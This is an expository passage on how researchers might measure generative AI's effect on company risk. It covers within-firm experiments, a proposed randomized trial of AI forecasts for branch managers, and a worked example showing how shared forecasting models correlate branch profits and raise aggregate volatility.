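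Researchers can run trials inside a large company instead. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (Fang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments involving millions of users and products at a large online retailer. Such experiments can measure AI's effect on sales very precisely, but each covers only one company, so they can't show how AI changes the risk of companies in general.

A company with many branches could give AI forecasts to a random half of its branch managers and record which projects they choose. This would test the theory about bolder managers far better than share prices can. It might still not show the effect on the company as a whole, which depends on whether the branches make mistakes at the same time.

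Suppose a company has 100 branches of equal size, and each branch's yearly profit has a standard deviation of 10. If the branches' profits are uncorrelated, good and bad results mostly cancel out, and the average profit per branch has a standard deviation of only 1. Then all the managers begin to rely on the same forecasting model, and the correlation between any two branches' profits rises to 0.2. The standard deviation of the average profit rises to about 4.6, but a comparison of individual branches would find no change in risk because each branch's profit is no more volatile than before.
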